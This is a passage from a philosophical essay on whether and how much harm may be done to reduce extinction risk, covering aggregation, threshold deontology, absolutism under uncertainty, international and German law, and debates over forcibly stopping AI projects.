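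If claims must instead be relevant across all states, even a remote chance that Anne is alive would take priority over relieving any number of people of chronic pain, which is just as hard to believe. Discounting the claims first avoids this result but causes a problem in another case. Suppose at most one of the 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody is, and nobody knows who the survivor might be. Each person's claim is discounted to 1 in 20,000, so a small benefit to a large enough group may take priority over the rescue, even though the rescuers would have to go if they knew who the possible survivor was.

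Steuwer thinks these failures support the ex ante view. They also weaken Curran's ex post result, since she too discounts claims before deciding which are relevant. Her ex ante result does not depend on that method.

### From aiding to killing

Arthur only has to choose whom to help. If he had to kill ten healthy people to fund the research, their claims would be even stronger than the patients', and limited aggregation would protect them at least as strongly. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk could not justify killing any known victim, even with 10¹⁶ future people at stake. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have claims just as living people do. But each of them would gain only a one-in-a-million improvement in prospects, and claims too weak to count are left out of the sum, however many there are.

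A larger reduction in the risk of extinction, such as one percentage point, raises the chance of survival of everyone alive by the same amount. Most people would agree that nobody has to run a 1 percent risk of death to save a stranger, so a claim of this size plausibly passes the Sacrifice Test. The ex post view gives the same answer, because extinction would kill everyone together and each claim against death is therefore discounted to the same 1 percent.

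It seems better to keep Curran's test even when the act kills people, and to use the required ratio to account for the difference between killing and failing to save. The obvious stricter test is whether someone could permissibly kill a bystander to avoid the smaller harm. But Victor may not kill Billy even to avoid certain death, so no claim would pass this test, and killing five people to save 10,000 would be wrong. Rodin might accept that result for intentional killing, but the test would rule out most lesser-evil justifications.

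Claims that pass the test count in full, so the number of people it is permissible to kill jumps at the threshold. Suppose claims become relevant when an act lowers the risk by at least 1 in 10,000. If the act lowers it by slightly less, killing anyone is impermissible. Once the reduction reaches 1 in 10,000, a required ratio of 1,000 makes it permissible to kill up to 800 people if only the living count, or 10 million if 100 trillion future people also count. A government could also cross the threshold by combining ten projects that each lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 into one programme. Barrington's complaint about cutoffs therefore applies here too, since what is permissible depends on whether the projects are treated as one act or ten.

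The filter therefore does little to protect the townspeople from the bombing of the laboratory. Each of them will die, but on the original estimates everyone else's chance of survival rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is probably enough to be relevant. Whether the government may drop the bombs then again depends on the required ratio.

### When nobody knows who will die

The ex ante view gives far less protection when the victims are anonymous. Suppose a government can release an airborne vaccine that will reach everyone on Earth. It will kill 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people through a rare reaction, and nobody knows which ones. If the vaccine lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it, but their risk of dying in an extinction falls by 10,000 times as much. Everybody's prospects improve, so nobody has an ex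 ante claim against the release.

The same would be true if the vaccine lowered the risk by only two in a million. It would save 16,000 living people in expectation and kill 8,000, or two saved for each death. That ratio is the same as in McMahan's case of the strike that saves 20 civilians and kills ten, which he judges disproportionate. But limited aggregation would have no competing claims to filter, because everyone gains on balance. The reduction would therefore justify killing 8,000 unknown bystanders, even though it is too small to justify killing one known bystander.

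The best defence of this result is that taking such a chance can be in everyone's interest. In one of Steuwer's examples, two boys will go blind without treatment. One treatment leaves both with the same impaired sight. The other gives one boy perfect sight and leaves the other boy somewhat worse off than the first treatment would, and nobody knows which boy will be lucky. If the gamble is better for each boy, refusing it for the sake of whichever boy turns out to be unlucky seems to help neither of them. The vaccine is likewise a good bet for everyone who receives it.

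But suppose a blood test could identify the 8,000 in advance. If the government could then shelter them from the vaccine, necessity would require it to run the test, because releasing the vaccine without sheltering them would cause avoidable deaths. The case is harder if nothing can protect them. Once their names are known, 8,000 people face certain death, and everyone else gains about two chances in a million. The release is then impermissible on the ex ante view, so a government could keep its permission to release the vaccine by not running the test.

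It would also know beforehand that any list of names would change its verdict. Wilkinson makes a very similar complaint about the archaeologist, who holds a judgement she knows any discovery would overturn. If every possible result of the test would show that the release was wrong, not knowing the result is a poor reason for going ahead.

A defender of the ex ante view can reply that it matters why the victims are unknown. If the reaction depends on chance events after the release, such as how much vaccine a person happens to breathe in, no one could identify the victims beforehand, and everyone shares the risk. If it depends on a gene, the 8,000 were never going to benefit, and the one-in-a-million figure reflects only the government's ignorance of who they are. Anonymity somewhat supports the release in the first case but does so very little in the second.

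If the release reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the government would not need to rely on the victims' anonymity. The release would save 80 million living people in expectation, or 10,000 for each person killed, which is ten times a required ratio of 1,000. If gains of one percentage point are large enough to be relevant, the release would still be proportionate even if the minister knew the names of all 8,000 people it would kill.

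## Absolute prohibitions, thresholds and caps on harm

If proportionality is only a ratio, the number of people someone may kill grows with the number she can save. But some acts seem wrong for reasons other than the ratio. Suppose the secret laboratory is too deep underground to bomb. The government could instead bomb a city in the same country and kill 50,000 civilians, which would frighten the country's leaders into destroying the virus. These deaths would be the means of preventing extinction, whereas the deaths around the laboratory were a side effect. Most people who believe in moral constraints think one of them forbids deliberately killing civilians.

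### Three kinds of limit

According to *absolutism*, some constraints never give way, so the government may not bomb the city even if everyone on Earth will otherwise die. According to *threshold deontology*, a constraint gives way once enough is at stake. A *cap* is a fixed limit on the harm one may do, even after the constraint has given way and however much good is at stake.

The next table compares these views on three acts, each certain to work. For illustration, the threshold is 100 million lives saved and the cap is 1 million deaths. All three acts save at least a thousand people for each person they kill, so the differences come only from the constraint and the cap.

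| View | Kill 50,000 to save 60 million | Kill 50,000 to save everyone else | Kill 5 million to save everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Threshold only | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Threshold and cap | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Anyone who thinks the constraint could ever give way must accept that it gives way when an act is certain to prevent otherwise certain extinction. No smaller disaster kills as many people, so such an act crosses any threshold that a smaller disaster could reach. A threshold set above the number of deaths in an extinction would never be crossed, which would make the view absolutist in practice.

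Once the threshold is met, it does not limit how many people the government may kill. Requiring that 1,000 people be saved for each person killed sets no practical limit either if 100 trillion future people count, because it would allow 100 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. A threshold deontologist who wants a cap has to argue for it separately.

Even philosophers known for strict constraints have hesitated to apply them in catastrophes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever the goal. But he says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether one may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) remarks that Nozick comes close there to taking back the absolutism he seems to endorse elsewhere. Extinction is presumably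 such a horror, but Nozick does not say in the footnote what one may do to avert it.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known exception for catastrophes. In a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and unusually horrifying, Walzer thinks political leaders may override the rule against attacking civilians. He argues that the threat of a Nazi victory could justify Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain stood alone and had no other effective way to strike back, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war. Most of the civilians killed by the bombing died after that point. Walzer gives no number for how many civilians leaders may kill in a supreme emergency.

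### Are thresholds arbitrary?

Larry Alexander argues in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that nobody can justify putting a threshold in one place rather than another. If torturing an innocent person becomes permissible when 1,000 lives are at stake, a defender of that threshold has to explain why the number isn't 900 or 2,000. Thresholds also have strange effects just below them. If 999 people are in danger, someone could endanger one more person and so make it permissible to torture the victim to save all 1,000.

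One reply is that a distinction can be real without having an exact boundary. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, two lives are clearly too few to justify bombing a city, and if any number is enough, 8 billion is. Uncertainty about the cases in between does not affect the case of certain extinction, but it does matter when the government can only slightly reduce the risk, because the expected number of lives saved could then fall at the disputed boundary.

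A better reply treats the constraint as a very strong reason that can be outweighed, instead of a rule that stops applying at a set number of lives. Killing an innocent person is a grave wrong, but the reasons for doing it become stronger as the number of lives at stake rises. The threshold is the point where the reasons for and against killing balance. One extra life matters little there, because the options are already almost equally bad. Endangering a thousandth person would also wrong her, and it would add only one more life to the reasons for torture.

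This answers most of Alexander's complaint, but it makes the constraint hard to distinguish from a high required ratio of deaths averted to deaths caused. If deliberately killing one civilian weighs as much as 2,000 deaths, a large enough future can outweigh the killing of any number of civilians. The least arbitrary kind of threshold therefore puts no cap on harm.

### Harm threatened and harm discounted

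The threshold might apply to the threatened harm or to that harm discounted by its probability. Suppose bombing the city would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and the threshold is again 100 million lives.

- **Harm threatened.** The virus threatens 8 billion people, far more than 100 million, so the constraint gives way. The bombing saves 80 million living people in expectation, or 1,600 for each civilian killed. That exceeds a required ratio of 1,000, so the government may bomb the city.
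- **Harm discounted.** The 80 million lives saved in expectation are fewer than 100 million. The constraint holds, and the government may not bomb the city.

If only the size of the threatened harm mattered, and not its probability, the constraint would already no longer apply anywhere, because 8 billion people are under some threat as long as nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses exist. The required ratio would still apply, but the constraint would add no further limit.

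It makes more sense to discount the lives at stake by the net risk reduction than by the probability that the threat is real. If that probability is 20 percent, discounting by it leaves 1.6 billion lives at stake, and the constraint no longer applies. But the bombing removes only a twentieth of the danger, and it is odd for the other nineteen twentieths to help justify it. Discounting this way would also lift the constraint when nobody could do anything about the threat.

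However, full discounting makes the constraint depend on the size of the future. With 100 trillion future people, the same bombing saves a trillion lives in expectation, which is 10,000 times what is needed to override the constraint. Walzer's two conditions suggest requiring instead that the danger be both grave enough and likely enough. If a government could deliberately kill civilians only when extinction was more likely than not, it could not bomb the city on a 20 percent chance that the virus is a real threat, however many future people there might be. But this rule sets a sharp cutoff in probability, so it faces the problems that Barrington raised for such cutoffs.

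### Absolutism when nobody is certain

An absolutist holds that no number of lives saved justifies killing an innocent person, so she does not need to set a threshold. She still has to say what to do when she is unsure whether an act would kill an innocent person.

Suppose a courier is about to board a plane with the virus, and the police can stop him only by shooting him dead. There is a 99 percent chance that he is one of the plotters and a 1 percent chance that he is an ordinary traveller whose bag they hid the virus in. Shooting him would prevent extinction either way. If it is absolutely wrong to intentionally kill anyone who is not liable, may the police shoot?

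Huemer considers three answers and finds a serious problem with each.

**If any chance of a violation is too much**, the police must let everyone die rather than take a 1 percent chance of wronging one man. The rule would also forbid almost everything people ordinarily do, because almost any act has a tiny chance of violating a constraint. For example, if breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, any act might break a promise that one has forgotten.

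If the constraint forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Even the government that bombs the city could point to a minuscule chance that everyone there is an enemy soldier.

**An act is forbidden if the probability that it is a violation exceeds some threshold, such as 10 percent.** Suppose two couriers are carrying the virus on different flights, and each is 9 percent likely to be innocent. The police may shoot either of them. But if they shoot both, they have a 17 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person, so it seems that they may not shoot both. Huemer thinks this is paradoxical, because if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, it should be permissible to do both.

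The absolutist could deny that these acts are independent and apply the 10 percent limit to everything an agent does, taken together. Huemer replies that this would abolish criminal courts. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was under a thousandth of the permitted level, over millions of trials they would almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the whole system would be absolutely forbidden.

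Alternatively, the limit could apply to the risk imposed on each individual. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier in a just war who could end it in any of three ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed:

- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is 10.1 percent likely to be an innocent civilian;
- bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are 10 percent likely all to be innocent civilians and otherwise all soldiers;
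- have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians.

Only shooting the brother exposes anyone to a risk above 10 percent, so if the soldier had to choose between shooting him and destroying a city, the rule would require destroying the city. The vaccine case, with its anonymous victims, raised a similar difficulty, but here the rule requires causing the certain death of a million people rather than taking a small chance of killing one.

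Huemer's own solution gives the constraint a large but finite weight and multiplies it by the probability of a violation. If killing an innocent person weighs as much as 2,000 deaths, a 1 percent chance of doing so weighs as much as 20, and the police should shoot. This handles risk easily, but it gives up absolutism, because extinction can outweigh a constraint with finite weight.

The philosopher Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that risk defeats any absolutist view that judges each act by itself and forbids it whenever its riskiness passes a fixed limit. He adds another objection. Suppose someone must choose between a 20 percent and a 90 percent chance of killing an innocent person, with the same benefits either way. A view with a 10 percent limit forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the first, which is obviously less bad.

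But Lee-Stronach proves that absolutists can avoid all these problems by comparing the available options and holding that no amount of good makes up for certain wrongs. He offers two rules that work this way.

The *lexicographic* rule is to choose the option with the least expected wrong and to consider the good only to break ties. It permits some risk of doing wrong, because every option may carry some. But the rule is extremely strict. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the slightest prospect of doing right would take priority over any amount of certain good. Under this rule, the police could not shoot the courier, because holding fire carries no risk of killing an innocent person.

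An absolutist could reply that failing to save 8 billion people would also wrong them. This would let the police shoot, but it might also let the government bomb the city, because bombing it would wrong far fewer people than failing to save the 8 billion. To keep the prohibition, the absolutist has to rank killing above every failure to save, which brings back the problem with the courier.

On the *bounded* rule, each additional good an act achieves adds less weight against a wrong, and the total always stays below the weight of the wrong. Suppose killing an innocent person weighs 100 and preventing extinction weighs at most 99. The government may not bomb the city, because that is certain to kill innocent people. The police may shoot the courier, because the expected wrong is only 1. These verdicts are much more plausible. But if preventing extinction weighs the full 99, the police could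 also shoot a courier who was 98 percent likely to be innocent, and the prohibition would hold only when they were almost sure of his innocence.

Lee-Stronach justifies both rules by arguing that the value of doing good depends on how one does it. He cites Kant's view that nothing else is good without a good will. On Lee-Stronach's account, if someone tortures a child to make a population happier, the happiness gives the act little or no moral value.

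This argument is persuasive when the benefit is extra happiness. But when the benefit is the survival of 8 billion people, their lives are worth just as much to them whether the government saved them by innocent means or by bombing a city. The absolutist can answer that the rule is about the moral value of the government's act, not the value of those lives, but must then explain why the act's moral value should matter more when everyone is about to die.

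### How many attackers one may kill

Constraints against harming the innocent do not protect people who are liable. So it may seem permissible to kill any number of plotters to prevent extinction, or to save a single person.

McMahan, in *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, imagines a woman who faces a thousand killers in rapid succession and will survive only if she kills them all. He expects most people to think that she may do so if all of them are culpable. But if each is only minimally responsible, like a careful driver whose car goes out of control, he finds it implausible that she may kill a thousand of them, or even a hundred, although he thinks she may kill one.

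Liability is judged attacker by attacker, so it is hard to explain why the number of attackers killed should matter. Frances Kamm concludes that if killing each attacker is proportionate, killing all of them is too. Rodin answers, as in his case of the 500 soldiers, that the total harm overrides the separate justifications for killing each one. McMahan objects that the same deaths would then be both justified and the reason not to act on their justification. He also thinks Rodin's answer would protect culpable killers as much as minimally responsible ones, because their culpability has already been counted in establishing their liability.

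On McMahan's account, killing just one attacker would be useless, because the next would kill the woman anyway, and nobody is liable to be killed if their death achieves nothing. Killing each attacker is useful only if she kills the rest, so one has to judge the killings together. This test, which he calls *proportionality in the aggregate*, depends on both how responsible the attackers are and how many would die. He accepts that an aggressor could exploit it by sending so many conscripts that resistance becomes disproportionate.

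A government could try the same trick by surrounding its laboratory with a million conscripts. If destroying the virus were certain to prevent extinction, the attack would save about 8,000 living people for each conscript killed, so the trick would almost certainly fail. If the attack lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 people in expectation, fewer than the number of conscripts. Killing them all might then be disproportionate, even if each conscript, considered alone, was liable to be killed. McMahan's test therefore limits attacks that achieve little, but it sets no cap on the number of attackers one may kill, because that number grows with the good at stake.

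### Candidate caps

A cap on harm must be justified by something other than a comparison with the good achieved. The four candidates below forbid different things, and each permits something at least as disturbing as what it forbids.

| Cap | An act it would forbid | An act it could still permit |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 million deaths | killing 1,000,001 people | torturing 10 million people who survive |
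| No more than 1 percent of humanity | killing 81 million people across the world | wiping out a nation of 50 million |
| No destruction of a community | wiping out an island nation of 10,000 | killing 1 percent of people in every country |
| No torture, slavery or genocide | torturing one child | killing a billion people as a side effect |

The main objection to caps is that obeying one could let everyone die while barely benefiting the people it protects. Suppose everyone will die next week unless a government kills 100 million people today, in which case everybody else will survive. If the government obeys a cap of 1 million deaths, the 100 million people will live only one week longer, and everyone else will die with them.

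Setting the limit at a fixed number of deaths does not resolve this well. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each act, each government or humanity as a whole. If each government had a limit of a million deaths, a hundred governments could together kill 100 million people without any of them exceeding it. A fixed number also does not adjust for population size. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive today, but they would be a tenth of humanity if only 10 million had survived an earlier disaster.

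Limiting deaths to a share of the population solves the problem of scale. But under a limit of 1 percent, the government would still have to let everyone die if the only way to save them was to kill 100 million people.

One could make the share depend on the risk by requiring that nobody's chance of survival fall, as with the vaccine. If the government picked its victims by lot, it could then kill up to 80 million people to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, however many future generations were at stake. If extinction were otherwise certain, it could kill almost everyone, since nobody would have a chance of survival to lose. This limit therefore avoids the objection, but it is not strictly a cap, because it rises as the act becomes more effective.

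By itself it is still too permissive, since it allows nearly one death for each life saved. Like the ex ante view, it is also much stricter when the victims are known, so it forbids bombing the city unless the people there would almost certainly die anyway.

A ban on destroying communities has a different rationale. Destroying a community also destroys its language and institutions, and puts the whole burden of saving everyone else on its members. A government choosing a city to bomb will seldom choose one of its own, so the ban also protects the people its decision-makers are most likely to undervalue. But if extinction is otherwise certain, the community will disappear even if the government obeys the ban.

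The objection is weakest against a ban on certain kinds of treatment. If the government could prevent extinction only by torturing someone to death, she would die with or without the ban, and the ban would spare her the torture. But if the government needed to torture her for only an hour and she would recover, she would die because of the ban, and she might well prefer the torture.

A defender of caps can point out that extinction is hardly ever certain. If the risk is 20 percent, the 100 million people who would be killed to prevent it have an 80 percent chance of surviving if left alone. A cap then protects them, and the objection that they would have died anyway is usually false.

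Governments may also be wrong when they claim that only a massacre can save humanity. Each massacre based on a false claim kills 100 million people for nothing, while each one based on a true claim saves 7.9 billion. Counting only the living, a cap saves lives overall if fewer than about one in 80 such claims is true. If 100 trillion future people also count, the cap saves lives only if fewer than one in a million is true. Someone who defends caps this way still has to take a position on future people.

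An absolutist can reject the comparison. If the government refuses to kill and everyone dies, the virus has killed them, not the government. The constraint limits what one may do to a person, and absolutists don't claim that respecting it keeps the most people alive. This position is consistent, but the absolutist must tell the people the constraint protects that they will die for a protection most of them would gladly give up. If they freely gave it up, killing them might not wrong them. The difficult cases are those in which there is no time to ask them or some refuse.

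### Survival in law

Article 25 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sometimes allows a state to plead necessity for breaking an international obligation. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed that obligation or of the international community as a whole.

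Bombing the town around the laboratory would probably fail this second requirement, because a state has an essential interest in the lives of 10,000 of its people. The article contains no exception for larger stakes, so the requirement works like a cap. A government could argue that extinction would harm the other state far more than the bombing, and philosophers can raise the same objection against any cap. In *Necessity in International Law*, Manton (2016) describes the plea as covering obligations to a "less imperilled State", but a threat to all humanity may leave no such state.

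A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation. This rule gives governments a reason not to create emergencies that only violence can solve. But if read strictly, it would also bar a state from saving everyone from a danger it had helped to create.

The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body of lawyers that drafted the articles, explains that a state cannot plead necessity to excuse breaching a *peremptory norm*, a rule from which no state may depart. Its list of these norms includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture. For example, "a genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide". These prohibitions rule out kinds of act, and there is no threshold of averted harm above which they lapse. If bombing a foreign laboratory counted as aggression, necessity could not excuse it. Even when the plea succeeds,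 the state may owe compensation, just as a person harmed as the lesser evil may have a claim to it.

The law governing conduct in war also generally leaves no room for the plea of necessity. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Necessity (as a defence)* explains that this law is already meant for emergencies.

The International Court of Justice (1996) had to consider survival directly when the UN General Assembly asked whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In its advisory opinion, the Court held that proportionality alone may not rule out their use in self-defence in every circumstance. But a proportionate use must also comply with the law of armed conflict, which prohibits methods of war that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets. A weapon that is unlawful in itself does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose.

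The Court thought nuclear weapons could scarcely be reconciled with these rules and concluded that using them would generally be unlawful. But it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven opponents had also voted against the finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, while the other four had voted for it.

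The opinion is about the survival of a state, and the Court observed that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation. A state that used them to save itself might therefore cause the kind of catastrophe that could otherwise justify extreme measures. The Court also did not derive a limit on the number of deaths from the law of genocide. Killing an enormous number of people is genocide only if the attacker intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. A government that bombed a city solely to frighten the city's leaders would lack that intent.

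Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in February 2006, in a case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had authorised the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. The court struck the provision down. It held that the federal parliament had no constitutional power to authorise this use of military weapons. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

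The government's defenders had argued that the passengers would die anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects human life equally, however long it is likely to last, and that officials on the ground would often be unsure what was happening on board. It also rejected as a fiction the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down if it is hijacked. The court held that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger.

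This is close to an absolute constraint, and the court applied it to people who could expect to live only a few more minutes. But the court did not decide whether a pilot or minister who shot down such a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. It also did not decide whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack is aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, since the provision dealt with lesser dangers. A virus that would kill everyone in Germany would destroy the German state, though its makers might not have that aim.

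## Disputes over stopping AI projects

In March 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a TIME essay that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. A public letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which he thought was far too little. He wanted countries to agree to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built one, others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

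Almost everyone would agree with Yudkowsky that extinction is worse than a nuclear war. But, as with the bombing of the secret laboratory, being sure that the threat is real does not make an airstrike proportionate, because another country might build the same thing a year later or the strike might start a war.

### A halt by treaty

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a weaker premise than Yudkowsky's. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10 percent and argue that even this is unacceptable.

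Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict some research, and the halt could last decades.

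Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak secrets. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would exploit the agreement, though less than on the present course. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier.

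That is a reasonable way to defend a ban that mostly causes financial loss and inconvenience, but it would not be enough to defend killing bystanders. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take stringent precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But those precautions are mainly inspections and safety equipment and don't involve killing anyone.

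The agreement provides for force. Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and visa bans, then add "Disrupt ASI development if needed", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The necessity test requires the coalition to use sanctions if they would work about as well as an attack. Otherwise, the coalition must justify the attack by what it would achieve beyond sanctions, not by the general case for the agreement.

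Judging by their own estimates, bombing one data centre while everyone else carries on would presumably delay AI development only briefly. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and the delay lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. If an attack must save 1,000 expected lives for each person it kills, it may kill up to 8,000 people, counting only people alive now. If every other country were obeying a ban, destroying the one remaining project might lower the risk by 5 points, and the limit would rise to 400,000. A treaty therefore makes an attack easier to justify, because no one else would replace the project. It should also make attacks rarer,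 since most countries would have agreed to stop.

### Data centres away from cities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear powers. Any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect its rivals to disrupt the attempt, perhaps first by covertly degrading its training runs and, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres.

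To keep this arrangement stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from population centres. Remote locations reduce the number of bystanders a strike would kill. Suppose destroying a data centre would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. This would save 80,000 living people in expectation, so the strike may kill up to 80. It would be proportionate if it killed 50 people inside a data centre in a desert, but not if the data centre were in a city and the strike also killed 2,000 neighbours.

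Moving data centres out of cities puts fewer civilians at risk, which also makes attacks on the centres easier to justify. This may be useful for deterrence, because a threat is more credible when carrying it out would not kill large numbers of civilians. A government that wanted to protect its project could instead build it beside a hospital. It would then share the blame for any patients killed in an attack, but the patients would still be entitled to protection.

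If responsibility for a threat is enough for liability, as McMahan holds, an engineer inside the building who knowingly trains a dangerous system may be liable. A night guard or an electrician has much less responsibility, and is probably a bystander on views that require culpability. Sabotaging the software would spare everyone inside, so the attacker has to choose that method if it would work about as well.

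Hendrycks and colleagues say states have two reasons to fear a rival's AI project. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI against other states. Only loss of control threatens extinction. A government that bombs a data centre to avoid domination cannot defend the bombing by counting all 8 billion people as saved, because it is protecting its own independence. If the domination were worldwide and permanent, the case for the bombing would rest mainly on protecting people not yet born.

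### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

The countries most likely to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if other governments came to believe that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They warn that adversaries might see the danger of nuclear escalation as "a price worth paying" to preserve their sovereignty. They offer this as a prediction and do not endorse it as a moral judgement. Most of the people harmed by nuclear escalation would have had no part in the decision to risk it.

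The table shows how much a possible war adds to the harm of an attack, assuming for illustration that the war would kill a billion people without causing extinction. It gives the amount by which the attack would have to lower the risk of extinction to be proportionate, leaving out anyone the attack kills directly.

| Chance that the attack starts the war | Expected deaths | Reduction needed at a ratio of 1,000, living people only | Reduction needed at a ratio of 1,000, with 100 trillion future people | Reduction needed at a ratio of 1, living people only |
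|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 million | 12.5 points | 0.001 points | 0.0125 points |
| 1 percent | 10 million | impossible | 0.01 points | 0.125 points |
| 10 percent | 100 million | impossible | 0.1 points | 1.25 points |

If only living people count and the ratio is 1,000, a 1 percent chance of war rules out the attack even if it would save everyone alive. If 100 trillion future people count too, the attack can carry a 10 percent chance of war if it lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. At this ratio, Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a nuclear exchange is therefore very hard to defend unless future generations count, in which case it is fairly easy.

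The last column is for someone who thinks the required ratio should not apply because the same people face both risks, as with the patient's operation. But a war would not threaten everybody equally. If it would kill half the people in the country under attack, a 10 percent chance of war gives each person there a 5 percent chance of dying in it. If the attack also lowers the risk of extinction by 2 points, their overall chance of dying rises by 3 points on average, while people in a distant neutral country may be better off. The attack sacrifices people in the first country for people in the second, so the required ratio should still protect those in the first.

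The attacking government and its enemy would share the blame for deaths caused by the enemy's retaliation. The attacker might deny responsibility because the enemy launched the missiles, but it could foresee the retaliation, and the dead would be just as innocent whoever killed them.

Both probabilities would also be hard to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. Two countries might each expect to win a war, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

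Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race makes war more likely even if nobody attacks a data centre. Leaders may have less time to decide in a crisis, and they may be quicker to fire their nuclear weapons if they fear that a rival will soon be able to destroy them. An attack that ended the race would also remove this danger, which would count in its favour. But an attack might well persuade the victim to try harder in secret, and the race would then continue.

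Patell and Guest suggest a less violent way to avoid such a war. The United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by making public promises or building respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. They admit that such promises are hard to believe if breaking them would bring enormous power. But other governments may be unsure whether AI can produce that much power, whether the United States is close to having it, and whether the Americans would abuse it. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. This would give a peaceful alternative to a government that fears domination, but not to one that fears the Americans will lose control of their AI, because a promise about how they will use it does not reduce that risk.

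### The blockade of OpenAI

Violence between states is an extreme case. In San Francisco, a court dealt with people who had locked a door.

According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on 22 February 2025 and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Prosecutors charged one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, with interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot.

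Stop AI believes that AI will probably cause human extinction and wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing it. Levy (2025) reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that three activists faced charges over a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters. Kaufmyn was the first of the group's members to stand trial in San Francisco. She planned to use the necessity defence, which, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), excuses illegal conduct meant to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evidence about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena.

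California's standard jury instruction on the necessity defense has six conditions. The defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and not created a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must have believed the act was necessary, a reasonable person would have to have believed it too, and she must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. The third condition is a weak proportionality test, since it doesn't require the harm averted to be many times the harm done.

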